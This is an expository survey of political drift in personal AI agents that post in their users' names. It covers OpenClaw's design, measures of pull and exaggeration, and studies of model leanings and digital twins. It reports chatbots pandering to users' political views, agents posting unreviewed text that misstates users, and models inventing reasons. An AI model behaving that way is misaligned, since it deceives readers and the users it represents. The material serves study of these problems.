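# Political drift in personal AI agents that post and argue on their users' behalf

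## Agents that speak for their users, and what counts as political drift

A personal AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that acts for one person. It can sort mail, book appointments and look things up, but it can also write posts, answer opponents and take part in policy discussions in its user's name. Readers will normally take such a post as the user's own opinion, but only part of it is. The model's own tendencies also affect which side the post favours, which reasons it gives and how heated it sounds. The post may therefore differ from what the user thinks, and a user who has handed over the writing may never notice. Political drift is a consistent difference of this kind.

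Agents of this kind already post in public on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and on Habermolt, a platform where agents submit opinions on policy questions while their users are away (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, *HABERMOLT*). Chinese, Iranian and Israeli groups have also used AI agents to run thousands of fake accounts meant to sway political discussion, according to a New York Times investigation reported by The Jerusalem Post (September 2026). Those accounts are different because they have no users whose views they could misrepresent.

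### The parts of an agent

A personal agent needs a model to produce text, a profile of the user, tools that act on the outside world, and a schedule that starts it when nobody is talking to it. OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, is a useful example because it keeps most of these parts in plain text files and documents them publicly. The user connects a model from outside, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, so switching models can change the posts even if the user and the profile stay the same.

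The profile is spread over several files, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* page lists as operating instructions, persona and tone, a description of the user, a daily log, and an optional long-term memory. The software loads the long-term memory only in private sessions, so an agent has less information about its user when it replies in a group chat. Under the current default rules in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the agent records what it learns about the user's preferences as commands that begin with words like "Always" or "Prefer". They must fit within 4,000 characters, and when a preference changes, the agent overwrites the old command so that no contradictions remain. This works well for meeting times but less well for political opinions. If someone favours rent control for old buildings, has doubts about it for new ones and wavered last spring, their view is hard to reduce to a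 command, and the doubts will probably be left out.

The persona file complicates this because it describes the agent's own character. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the instruction "Have opinions," and its *SOUL.md personality guide* provides a ready-made prompt that makes the agent rewrite the file so that it holds strong opinions and commits to a position. By default, the agent speaks as itself in group chats unless the user asks it to post on their behalf, which in principle keeps the two voices separate. But when the user does ask, the model's prompt contains both an instruction to have strong views and a description of the user's views.

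Agents get their tools largely through "skills", folders of instructions that explain how to use a particular service. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described how the forum spread this way. A user sent the agent a link to a skill file containing the commands for registering an account, reading threads, posting and commenting. The file also included a recurring task to fetch new instructions from the Moltbook site at intervals of four hours or more and follow them. OpenClaw also has its own timer. According to its *Heartbeat migration* page, a new installation sets up a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes and reports to the owner by private message. The agent needs a further instruction, from the user or from a skill, to post publicly.

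### One post, from instruction to publication

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Keep an eye on the city's housing forum, and if rent control comes up, put my side of it." The agent saves this as a scheduled job. Some hours later the timer fires, and the software assembles a prompt from the operating rules, the persona, the user file, any earlier conversation still in the session, and the text of the job. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence on Moltbook, where the timer starts the agent on a checklist of browsing the feed, writing posts, commenting, and voting.

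In the housing example, the model calls a tool to fetch the new threads, finds one on rent control and drafts a reply. It then calls the posting tool, which publishes the reply from the user's account before anyone has read it. Afterwards the agent can log what it did, and every few days a scheduled review adds lasting points from the log to the user's profile. A post that overstated the user's view could this way be recorded in the profile as a fact about her.

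OpenClaw's default rules now require less approval from the user before an agent posts in public. An earlier version of the rules, in *AGENTS.md*, required the agent to ask the user before sending any tweet or public post, and defined the agent in group chats as a participant, "not their voice or their proxy". The current rules let the agent post freely wherever the user has asked it to, and require it to ask only before public actions that the user did not request. A single standing request, like the one about the housing forum, can therefore cover any number of posts that the user never sees.

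In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) calls this arrangement "delegated agency", in which people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, and an automated system acts on them. The firm adds that the platform and the underlying model may also shape the agent's behaviour. Drift can arise from these other influences.

### How much the user hands over

The housing example is at one end of a range. At the other end, the user writes a draft and the model polishes it. Her stance and reasons are already in the draft, and she reads the result before it goes out. Drift here means that an edit changed something she had said, as when "never" becomes "rarely" or the model cuts an angry sentence because it read badly.

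A short instruction leaves much more open. "Write a reply against the new bus lane, it'll kill the shops" gives a side and one reason. The model fills in how strongly to object, what else to argue and whether to concede anything to people who take the bus. The user still sees the text, but she has to check it against a view she may never have put into words.

Posting with no review removes even that check. It also leaves the agent to decide whether to speak at all and in which discussion. On Habermolt, a user can be more involved, by sending her agent to a particular debate after an interview on the topic, or less involved, by letting it pick debates on a timer and write from memory. Choosing the topic is itself a political act. An agent could reproduce every one of its user's opinions perfectly and still give a skewed picture of her by posting about immigration every day and never about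 schools.

Findings about one degree of delegation may not apply to another. A study of drafts that users write and a model polishes could understate the drift that occurs when agents post without review, because the user's own words constrain the model. It could also overstate that drift, because an agent with a long profile has information about its user that an editing tool given one paragraph lacks.

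### Stance, framing, tone and drift

A post can depart from its user in stance, framing or tone. *Stance* is a position for or against a proposition, such as "the city should cap rents", including how strongly the person holds it. *Framing* is the choice of reasons, values and facts used to present the stance. Two people may both oppose a rent cap, one because owners have a right to set their own prices and the other because caps discourage building, and a reader would see their politics differently. *Tone* is the emotional and social register, such as angry, friendly or confident.

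*Political drift* is a systematic difference between the political views a user holds and those the agent expresses for that user. An agent can drift in its first post, because drift is measured against the user's views, not the agent's earlier posts. A shift toward the political centre counts as drift like any other. If a user firmly opposes rent control and the agent posts a balanced survey of both sides, the agent has drifted.

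### Faithful to what?

The definition depends on "the views a user holds", and there are at least three ways to pin that down.

One standard is what the user *has said*. It is useful because anyone can check the agent's text against the user's past posts, interview answers and saved notes. Habermolt routinely uses a language model to rate each of the agent's unreviewed actions for the risk that it misrepresents the user, with the user's stored memory as the reference. But these records go out of date, they don't cover new questions, and a personal agent has often written them itself.

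Another standard is what the user *would say* if she had the time and were present. Low and colleagues credit Jarrett and colleagues (2025) with a formal version, "digital representation", which requires an agent to produce the same collective outcome the person would have. This covers new questions, but an agent could argue quite differently from its user and still pass if the group ended up in the same place. Matching what the user would say also includes her faults, so a polite and accurate post does not meet that standard if she would have been rude or got a statistic wrong.

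The remaining candidate is what the user *would endorse on reflection* after reading the post. This fits the older idea of a representative as a trustee who uses judgement, while the other two candidates are closer to a delegate who carries a message. It is attractive because people sometimes recognise a better statement of their view than they could have produced. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a well-written post may persuade the user of something she did not believe before, and her approval then counts as proof that the agent was faithful. Low and colleagues ran into this problem on Habermolt. When a user corrects an opinion, the platform cannot tell whether the agent misrepresented her or her view has changed, so they suggest having users choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind".

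The standards can disagree about a single post. A user might have demanded rent caps on every building two years ago, but would write something milder today, and would exempt new construction after an evening's reading. If her agent posts in favor of the exemption, the post contradicts her record and probably differs from what she would write today, but it matches the view she would reach on reflection. For posts in a person's own name, the "would say" standard seems the best fit, because readers will take the posts as what that person would say. Researchers can't observe what a user would have said in a post she never wrote, so they have to approximate it, most simply by asking for her position before the agent writes.

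### Pull, exaggeration and homogenisation

Scoring the user's stance and the post's stance separately shows that drift can mean several different things. The figures that follow are invented and use a scale from −100 (completely against a proposition) to +100 (completely for it).

A user at +40 has an agent whose post comes out at +45. A mirror-image user at −40, with the same software, gets a post at −25. The shifts are +5 and +15. Both posts moved towards the "for" end, and *directional pull*, the part of the drift that moves users on both sides the same way, is the average of the two shifts:

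pull = (5 + 15) / 2 = +10

The shifts are unequal, though, so pull cannot be the whole story. *Exaggeration* is drift that makes each user more extreme on that user's own side. It would push the supporter up the scale and the opponent down it, so it shows up as half the difference between the shifts:

exaggeration = (5 − 15) / 2 = −5

The minus sign indicates *moderation*, the reverse of exaggeration. Apart from the pull, each post landed 5 points closer to the middle than the user's own position. The supporter's post moves up 10 points from the pull and down 5 from moderation, for a net shift of +5. The opponent's post moves up 10 points from the pull and another 5 from moderation, because the middle is above the opponent's position of −40, for a net shift of +15.

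Someone who saw only the supporter's move from +40 to +45 would conclude that the agent makes people slightly more extreme, when in this example it makes them less extreme. Separating exaggeration from pull requires testing users on both sides and giving each side equal weight. Suppose an agent exaggerates everyone's position by 10 points and has no pull, and a researcher tests it on 75 supporters and 25 opponents. The plain average of all the shifts is (75 × 10 − 25 × 10) / 100 = +5, which looks like a pull towards "for" but only reflects the larger number of supporters in the sample. Averaging within each side first, and then averaging the two results, gives the correct pull of 0.

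*Homogenisation* is the loss of differences between users, and it can happen even when both of those numbers are zero. Suppose three supporters hold positions of +20, +40 and +60, and three opponents hold positions of −20, −40 and −60. If the agent posts at +40 for every supporter and −40 for every opponent, the shifts cancel within each side, so there is no pull and, on average, no exaggeration. But the six positions have become two, and the lukewarm supporter now sounds exactly like the committed one. Moderation also brings people together, by narrowing the gap between the camps (from 80 points to 70 for the first pair of users), but homogenisation within a camp shows up only when someone measures the spread there. Homogenisation can also happen without any change of stance. If a hundred users oppose a tax for a hundred different reasons and their agents all write about economic growth,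 the posts keep the users' stances but lose their different reasons.

Random error tends to cancel out over many posts or users, while pull and exaggeration remain. If the agent ran four times for the user at +40, the posts might come out at +55, +30, +42 and +33. Every one misses, but their average is exactly +40. Random error differs even more sharply from homogenisation, because it scatters posts further apart. That scatter can hide the loss of users' own range of opinion. An agent that ignored its users and picked positions at random would produce a wide range of opinions unrelated to theirs. The comparison therefore has to match each post with its own user, since a wide spread across the whole group proves little.

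Noise can look like drift near the ends of the scale. A post for someone at +95 can miss by at most 5 points upwards but by much more downwards, so errors there tend towards the middle and look like moderation. Even when errors cancel out on average, they still misrepresent individual users. A user whose only post this week came out at +55 has been misrepresented by 15 points, and her readers will not see the other three posts that offset the error.

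## The political leanings of the underlying models

A profile never covers everything. If a user has told her agent a lot about rent control and nothing about nuclear power, and the agent posts about nuclear power anyway, the model has to supply a position itself. A model's *default leaning* is the position it tends to express when it has no user's view to go on. A default leaning can cause drift but isn't the same as drift, since a model that leans left by default might still write faithfully for a conservative. Most of the evidence on leanings comes from chatbots and writing requests with no profile attached.

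### Where a leaning comes from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can shift its political leanings. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text and picks up the mix of opinions in it. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Developers may also reward answers that fit their written policy on how the model should handle politics. Finally, a system prompt places standing instructions before every conversation, which changes the model's answers without changing the model itself.

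*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research that tested several of these causes. Feng and colleagues (2023) traced political bias from pretraining text through fine-tuning to the tasks a model later performs. Rozado showed that light fine-tuning can move a model to any chosen place on the political spectrum. Potter and colleagues (2024) found that 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, and that the preference was stronger after training on instructions and human ratings. Fulay and colleagues (2024) found that training a model to be truthful made it lean left, so a leaning can appear unintentionally.

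It is still unclear how much each stage of training contributes to a current commercial model's political leanings. Lucau and Voicu (2026) point out in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* that outsiders can't inspect the training text or the goals of the later training. The effect of written policies is hard to isolate for the same reason. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a principle of treating viewpoints with equal depth. The company sets out this principle in Claude's constitution, rewards it during training and repeats it in its system prompts. But the scores it reports are for finished models, so they can't show how much the principle contributed.

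System prompts are easier to test, because the same model can run with and without one. Phan and colleagues tested Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions and found that they made Claude's framing more symmetrical and its answers less helpful, by about the same amount. Agent software such as OpenClaw normally accesses a model through the developer's programming interface (API), which uses the agent's own files in place of the consumer app's system prompt.

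### Why different tests give different answers

The oldest method of measuring a model's political leanings is the questionnaire. According to Lucau and Voicu, Rozado gave 24 models eleven political orientation tests and most came out left of centre. Questionnaires are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare, but Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that rewording the questions in such tests changes the answers a lot.

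The research studio Convovo ran a blunter test, asking two models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 American races, without hedging. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The consumer apps declined the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection carries less weight for personal agents, which use the API. But the percentages may overstate the strength of the preference, because a model that slightly prefers one party will name that party almost every time. Chatbots usually decline to choose when they can. *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (Catalan News, 2026) reports that they mostly avoided naming a party in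 Spain, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to state a preference.

Writing requests come closer to what an agent does. A researcher asks the model for an essay or a post and scores which side it takes. In paired requests, the researcher asks for the same kind of text from opposite sides and compares the results. Refusal rates measure how often the model won't write at all. These methods can give different results. A forced choice shows which side the model picks when it can't abstain, while paired requests show whether people on both sides get equal help. A model could pick Democrats every time and still write equally good speeches for both parties.

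Some of what looks like a political leaning may be ignorance. Lucau and Voicu asked six models to write the official rationale for 15 Romanian law proposals and compared the results with the real rationales. The best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for similarity, but all six made up plausible reasons when a proposal arose from particular local politics. Lucau and Voicu consider these invented reasons a bigger risk for legislators than stable bias. The study was small and relied on a model as judge, but an agent arguing about one city's rent rules is in much the same position, and the reasons it invents would appear under the user's name.

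### The Swedish election study

The largest recent test of political writing by AI models was run before Sweden's September 2026 election. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) combined 107 policy propositions, mostly from popular online voter guides, with 77 writing tasks adapted from real users' requests, such as opinion pieces, speeches and tweets. Each combination had a neutral version, one calling the proposition a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. The researchers gave the resulting 24,717 Swedish-language prompts to each of six models in July and August 2026, for a total of 148,302. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades from fully for to fully against the proposition, with a separate category for refusals.

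| Model | Propositions where most neutral requests produced one-sided support | Propositions where most produced balanced text | Argued for when asked | Argued against when asked | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 90.6% | 98.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 82.9% | 97.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 92.8% | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 85.3% | 99.3% | 0.1% |
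| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 83.3% | 98.0% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 93.2% | 97.0% | 0.7% |

Support here means agreement with the proposition as written, which could be a wealth tax or a ban on burqas, so the table does not measure whether a model leans left or right. The wording of the neutral requests also favours support. One of them is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro". Given such wording, it is unsurprising that no model mostly argued against any proposition in this condition.

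Grok gave more conservative answers than the other five models on three questions about immigration and gender. On a scale from −2 to +2, it scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46, against +0.83 for the others) and supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92, against +0.79). A general tendency to agree can't explain both gender results, because the conservative answer is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

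The party results are weaker. All six models came out numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a finding that the models favour no party. The voter guides also record parties' answers as ±1 or ±2, never 0, so a model that wrote balanced text on everything would measure as closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever side that party was on. This could account for some of GPT's closeness to the centre-left.

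The results on following instructions are the most useful for a personal agent. Even GPT, which was balanced on 77 propositions when given no stance, took the requested side at least 83% of the time. A stated stance therefore overrides most of the default leaning, at least in the choice of side. On average, the models failed to take the requested side about 12% of the time when asked to support a proposition and under 2% when asked to oppose one, so a user campaigning for a change could get a less reliable advocate than a neighbour who wants to stop it. The researchers had not yet finished checking the classifier against human coders, so small gaps between models deserve little weight.

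A model's willingness to write can also depend on the type of text. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a model may refuse to write a persuasive social media post and still write a policy memo on the same issue, but they pooled their writing tasks and did not estimate this difference. One of Anthropic's tests provides better evidence.

### Developers' even-handedness tests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test that gives a model paired requests from opposing political sides and uses another model to grade whether both answers are equally deep and engaged. The models tested mostly did well. Fortune (2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%, Grok 4 at 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 at 89% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%.

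In September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a single model. Their *System Card* (2026) gives newer figures from 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic attributes the gain to requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and for texts meant to convince the user of one. Mythos 5 had therefore been less fair in persuasive writing, which is what an agent produces when it argues for its user.

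Anthropic chose the topics, defined fairness and used its own model as the grader. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a recheck of a subsample of 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, and on inspection GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the request asked. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI also tested its own models and found in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's method scores single answers for five kinds of bias and does not compare the help given to opposing sides, so its results and Anthropic's aren't directly comparable.

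Anthropic published its prompts, so outsiders can run them. When Phan and colleagues did, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 only 53%. Grok 4, an earlier version, had scored 96% when Anthropic tested it. The grading may have differed, but a user who picked Grok for her agent because of the older score could have been badly misled.

Even a high score would not rule out drift. Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, and on its consumer app Fable 5.1 did so more often than any other recent Claude model. Such acknowledgments help someone who is asking a question, but in a post under the user's name, they may concede points she never conceded. A model that adds one to every post treats both sides equally but makes every user's stated views more moderate.

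### Training models to be consistent

Models can favour a side without stating any opinion. In an example from Phan and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined the matching request about Islam, calling it a "blanket attack", and offered something more guarded. The researchers assembled 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and had models argue for and against each. They used two scores. Sentiment Consistency measures whether the rhetoric and framing match across a pair, using a list of 38 techniques such as leaving out inconvenient facts. Helpfulness Consistency measures how directly each answer fulfils the request.

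All the leading models the researchers tested scored below 50% on matching rhetoric, from 25.2% for Grok 4.3 to 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The scores depend on how strict the judge is, but the ranking held up when they switched judges.

A model can raise its score for consistent rhetoric by hedging everything, but then it helps nobody. If it instead adopts the slant of every request, it scores well on helpfulness but becomes manipulative in whatever direction the user chooses. The Center for AI Safety's *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* warns that training for helpfulness alone could produce equally exaggerated arguments for every subject. A personal agent that hedged everything would moderate every user's posts, while one that adopted each user's slant could exaggerate them.

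To block both shortcuts, the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts. The model wrote answers, a judge scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. On half the prompts the reward depended only on helpfulness. On the other half it was a product:

reward = balance × helpfulness

An answer gets the highest balance score when it falls midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer to the same request. Because the scores are multiplied, a perfectly balanced answer still scores low if it dodges the question. The model's score for matching rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than those of any other model tested. On Anthropic's public test, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged answers during training and GPT-5.5 judged the results, so the gains can't come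 from fitting a single judge's scoring.

The midpoint's fairness depends on the sample answers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote. The topics were American and Western, and each test was a single exchange in which the model had no particular user to represent. Someone far from the midpoint needs an agent that will move away from it when asked. The helpfulness half of the training should encourage this, but the study did not test it.

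### Models that mirror the user

A model's political leaning also depends on what it has been told about the user. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models with no information about the user, then with a left-wing user and a right-wing one. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reports that all the models except Grok 4.1 started left of the midpoint, some only barely. When told the user's politics, all 21 moved towards them. Llama 3.1 8B moved least, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano moved most. Answers to left-wing and right-wing users differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption or democratic institutions. The researchers suspect that human raters reward agreement and so teach it to the model. They found that model size alone did not explain the differences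 between models.

Chatbots can shift towards a user's political views even when she doesn't state them outright. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which other language models played users who revealed their views only indirectly, over several turns on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, most strongly for extreme characters, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts to different users.

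The effect seems much weaker for real people. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users sent election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. In the preliminary results, answers with memory on moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. Ordinary chat histories may contain few political clues, whereas the simulated users talked about politics from the start. An agent that posts about politics could be closer to the simulated case, since its user will probably have told it her views.

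Mirroring a user's views is a fault in a chatbot, but it could be a safeguard in an agent that writes in the user's name, because it moves the text away from the model's default and towards the user's position. Suppose, with invented numbers on the scale from −100 to +100, that a model's default on rent caps is +10 and it writes for users at +40 and −40. If it moves only halfway from its default to each user, the posts come out at +25 and −15. Their average is 5 points above the users' average (a pull of +5), and they are on average 20 points less extreme than the users' views (moderation of 20 points). If it moves all the way, both kinds of drift disappear.

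That works only if the model's estimate of the user's position is accurate. If the model has only the labels "for" for one user and "against" for the other, and treats them as +70 and −70, complete mirroring produces posts at +70 and −70. The pull is still zero, but each user sounds 30 points more extreme than she is. Everyone with the same label also gets the same post. The Brazilian researchers found that mirrored answers leave out facts and opinions that conflict with the user's side, which for a user with mixed feelings could include her own doubts.

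### What neutrality could mean

The tests above assume some idea of neutrality, and people disagree about which one is right. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Anthropic's standard is equal treatment, meaning that opposing requests get answers of the same depth and quality. Anyone can check this without deciding who is correct, which is a large practical advantage. The standard works less well where the evidence strongly favors one side, as on vaccine safety, because it can make a weak case look stronger than it is.

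Aiming for the middle has a different problem, which Phan and colleagues concede: the midpoint on an issue may not be where most people stand. They suggest that developers might instead copy the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before recommending policy. The middle also differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues found no reliable party preference in Sweden, while a similar test in the United States, by Röttger and colleagues (2026), placed every model nearer the Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite Fisher and colleagues (2025), who argue that complete political neutrality is impossible and that developers can only approximate it.

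In American politics the argument is mostly about who controls the models. In a speech on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance claimed that the people building AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, replies that Vance overlooks Elon Musk, the one developer who has been caught doing it. Vance has a point, because a few companies shape what very many people read, and most models lean left on questionnaires. But a left lean is poor evidence of intent, because training a model to be truthful can produce one by itself. The clearest statement of intent comes from Musk, who, according to the Swedish researchers, has said he wants Grok closer to his own views.

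A personal agent needs a different standard from any of these, because its user has asked it to take her side. It should represent users across the political spectrum with equal accuracy, so that a conservative's posts match her views as closely as a socialist's match his. The even-handedness scores don't measure this, because they compare the two texts with each other, not with a particular user's views.

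## How an agent works out what its user thinks

If a user has never told her agent what she thinks about nuclear power, her profile may still contain the answer under another heading, for example if she once mentioned marching against a reactor. Otherwise, the model can try to infer her view from what it has about her and general knowledge of what similar people think. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports both processes in simulations of 1,052 American adults. For example, the model could infer that a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

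A *digital twin* is a model that answers new questions as a particular person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every digital twin as "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs captures a whole person. How much is lost depends on the inputs. In the current version of their study, Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 different information about the same people and had it predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They removed those answers from the information they gave it.

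| Information about the person | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always picking the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

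People changed their answers to about a fifth of the questions after two weeks, so 79.5% is a fairer target than 100%. The poor result for paragraphs people wrote about themselves matters for personal agents because OpenClaw's file describing its user may contain little more than such a paragraph.

A useful profile doesn't have to be long, though. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, and to 68.7% when they replaced the interview with bullet points. So an agent's short memory notes could keep most of what predicts a survey answer. But multiple-choice questions don't measure everything the notes leave out, such as a person's doubts or reasons.

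### What fills the gaps

By the researchers' count, people stated their answers to about one survey question in ten during the two-hour interviews, and gave some basis for inferring their answers to about another four in ten. For the remaining half, the model had to rely on something other than the person's own words.

A simple formula extends the earlier example of a model that moves only partway from its default to its user, although no model calculates its answer this way:

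predicted stance = w × (stance the profile points to) + (1 − w) × (fallback)

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the profile contains more information about the issue. Suppose a user is at −60 on nuclear power, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the model's default is +20. If her profile contains only weak evidence of her opposition, so that w is 0.25, the prediction is 0.25 × (−60) + 0.75 × 20 = 0, which represents a firm opponent as neutral. If w is 0.75, the prediction is −40, which correctly shows that she is opposed but understates how strongly.

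Park and colleagues found this pattern when they compared predictions with those of a simulation that had no information about the person. Predictions from demographics agreed with that simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Predictions from interviews and surveys together agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time.

The fallback need not push everyone to the left, however. On 92 questions related to ideology, the demographic predictions were only 0.03 standard deviations more liberal than people's real answers, and the richer ones were 0.01 more conservative. The larger distortion was that the model made people's opinions too consistent with their ideology. The average strength of the correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic predictions and 0.38 in the richer ones.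 If the model infers from a user's views on rent that she is left-wing, it may also attribute to her left-wing views she doesn't hold. An average over the whole group can hide this kind of exaggeration.

### Party labels and demographics

If a user's profile labels them "left-wing", the model predicts their view on nuclear power from what left-wing people tend to think, so someone on the left who wants more reactors gets a post that misstates their view. The model uses age, region and education in the same way, but these usually carry less information about a particular issue.

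A political label can also make a model less accurate about the person it describes. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had open models simulate the choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had made between pairs of policies. The prompts contained each person's demographics and, in some versions, a number placing the person on a left-right scale. In the Chilean tests, adding the number made the simulated people easier to sort into left and right but lowered their agreement with the real people, in all six comparisons.

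The prompt was partly to blame because it did not explain which end of the scale was which. With one model, Qwen3-32B, the policies that divided the simulated Chilean left from the right had a correlation of about −0.44 with those that divided the real ones, so the model had the divide partly backwards. After the researchers labelled the ends "extreme left" and "extreme right", the correlation rose to about +0.41. The model then had the divide between the two camps roughly right, but its agreement with individual people, which had been barely better than a coin toss, improved by only about 4 percentage points.

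The simulated people also resembled each other far too much. In the main comparisons, the variance of their positions was between 0.4% and 10.5% of the variance among the real participants. Swapping the order of the two policies changed 12% to 31% of the choices. These were fairly small open models, and a current commercial model might do better, but a profile that says only "centre-left, 45, lives in Lyon" would still give it too little information to determine the user's views.

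### Past posts

A user's old posts contain her actual opinions, vocabulary and temper, so they ought to solve many of these problems. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, using 1,186 real X users who had discussed the 2024 American presidential election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families wrote replies to the same tweets the users had answered. In one condition the model received only a score for the user's political leaning, and in the other it received the user's name, bio and 30 earlier tweets, but no score. A classifier then labelled each reply pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

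With only the score, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time. With the tweets, this rose to 95%. But the tweets also made the agents take sides much more often for users whom the researchers had classed as neutral, and the share of neutral replies for these users fell from 71% to 13%.

Getting 95% of replies on the right side sounds like success, but real partisans don't support their party in every reply. Nudo and colleagues scored each reply by its distance from the user's overall leaning, with +1 for Republican, 0 for neutral and −1 for Democratic:

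loss = |user's leaning − reply's leaning| / 2

When a Republican user writes a reply that mentions neither party, the loss is |1 − 0| / 2 = 0.5. An agent that praises Trump every time has a loss of 0, so it appears more consistent than the person it imitates. The larger Mistral and DeepSeek models showed this pattern clearly when they had the tweets. The researchers call it "generative exaggeration" and found it more often for right-leaning than left-leaning users.

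The same thing happened to style. About 4% of the users' own tweets had a hashtag and 13% had an emoji, while over 49% of Mistral's replies contained them. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's replies as in the real ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often. Around 5% of the users' replies were toxic by the researchers' measure. The models produced few toxic replies when given only a leaning score, but the Gemini models exceeded the human rate when given the tweets.

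Some of the lost neutrality may be legitimate. The researchers counted a user as neutral if the average score of at least 50 tweets was close to zero, and someone who defends Trump on trade and Harris on abortion can have the same average as someone who never takes sides. An agent that imitates one of that user's partisan tweets is repeating a view the user expressed. The tweets also came from a collection about the election, so the agents never saw the users talking about football or their children, and a limit of 100 characters per reply left little room for nuance. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a personal agent that learns from its user's political posts has much the same problem, because people mostly post about politics when they feel strongly.

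### Questionnaires

A questionnaire avoids that problem by asking everyone the same things, including things they would never post about, but it is still only as useful as its questions are relevant to the new topic. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built digital twins from people's answers to over 500 questions and tested them in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. It measured accuracy as one minus the average error, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographics, 0.734 for a model with no personal data, and 0.629 for random answers.

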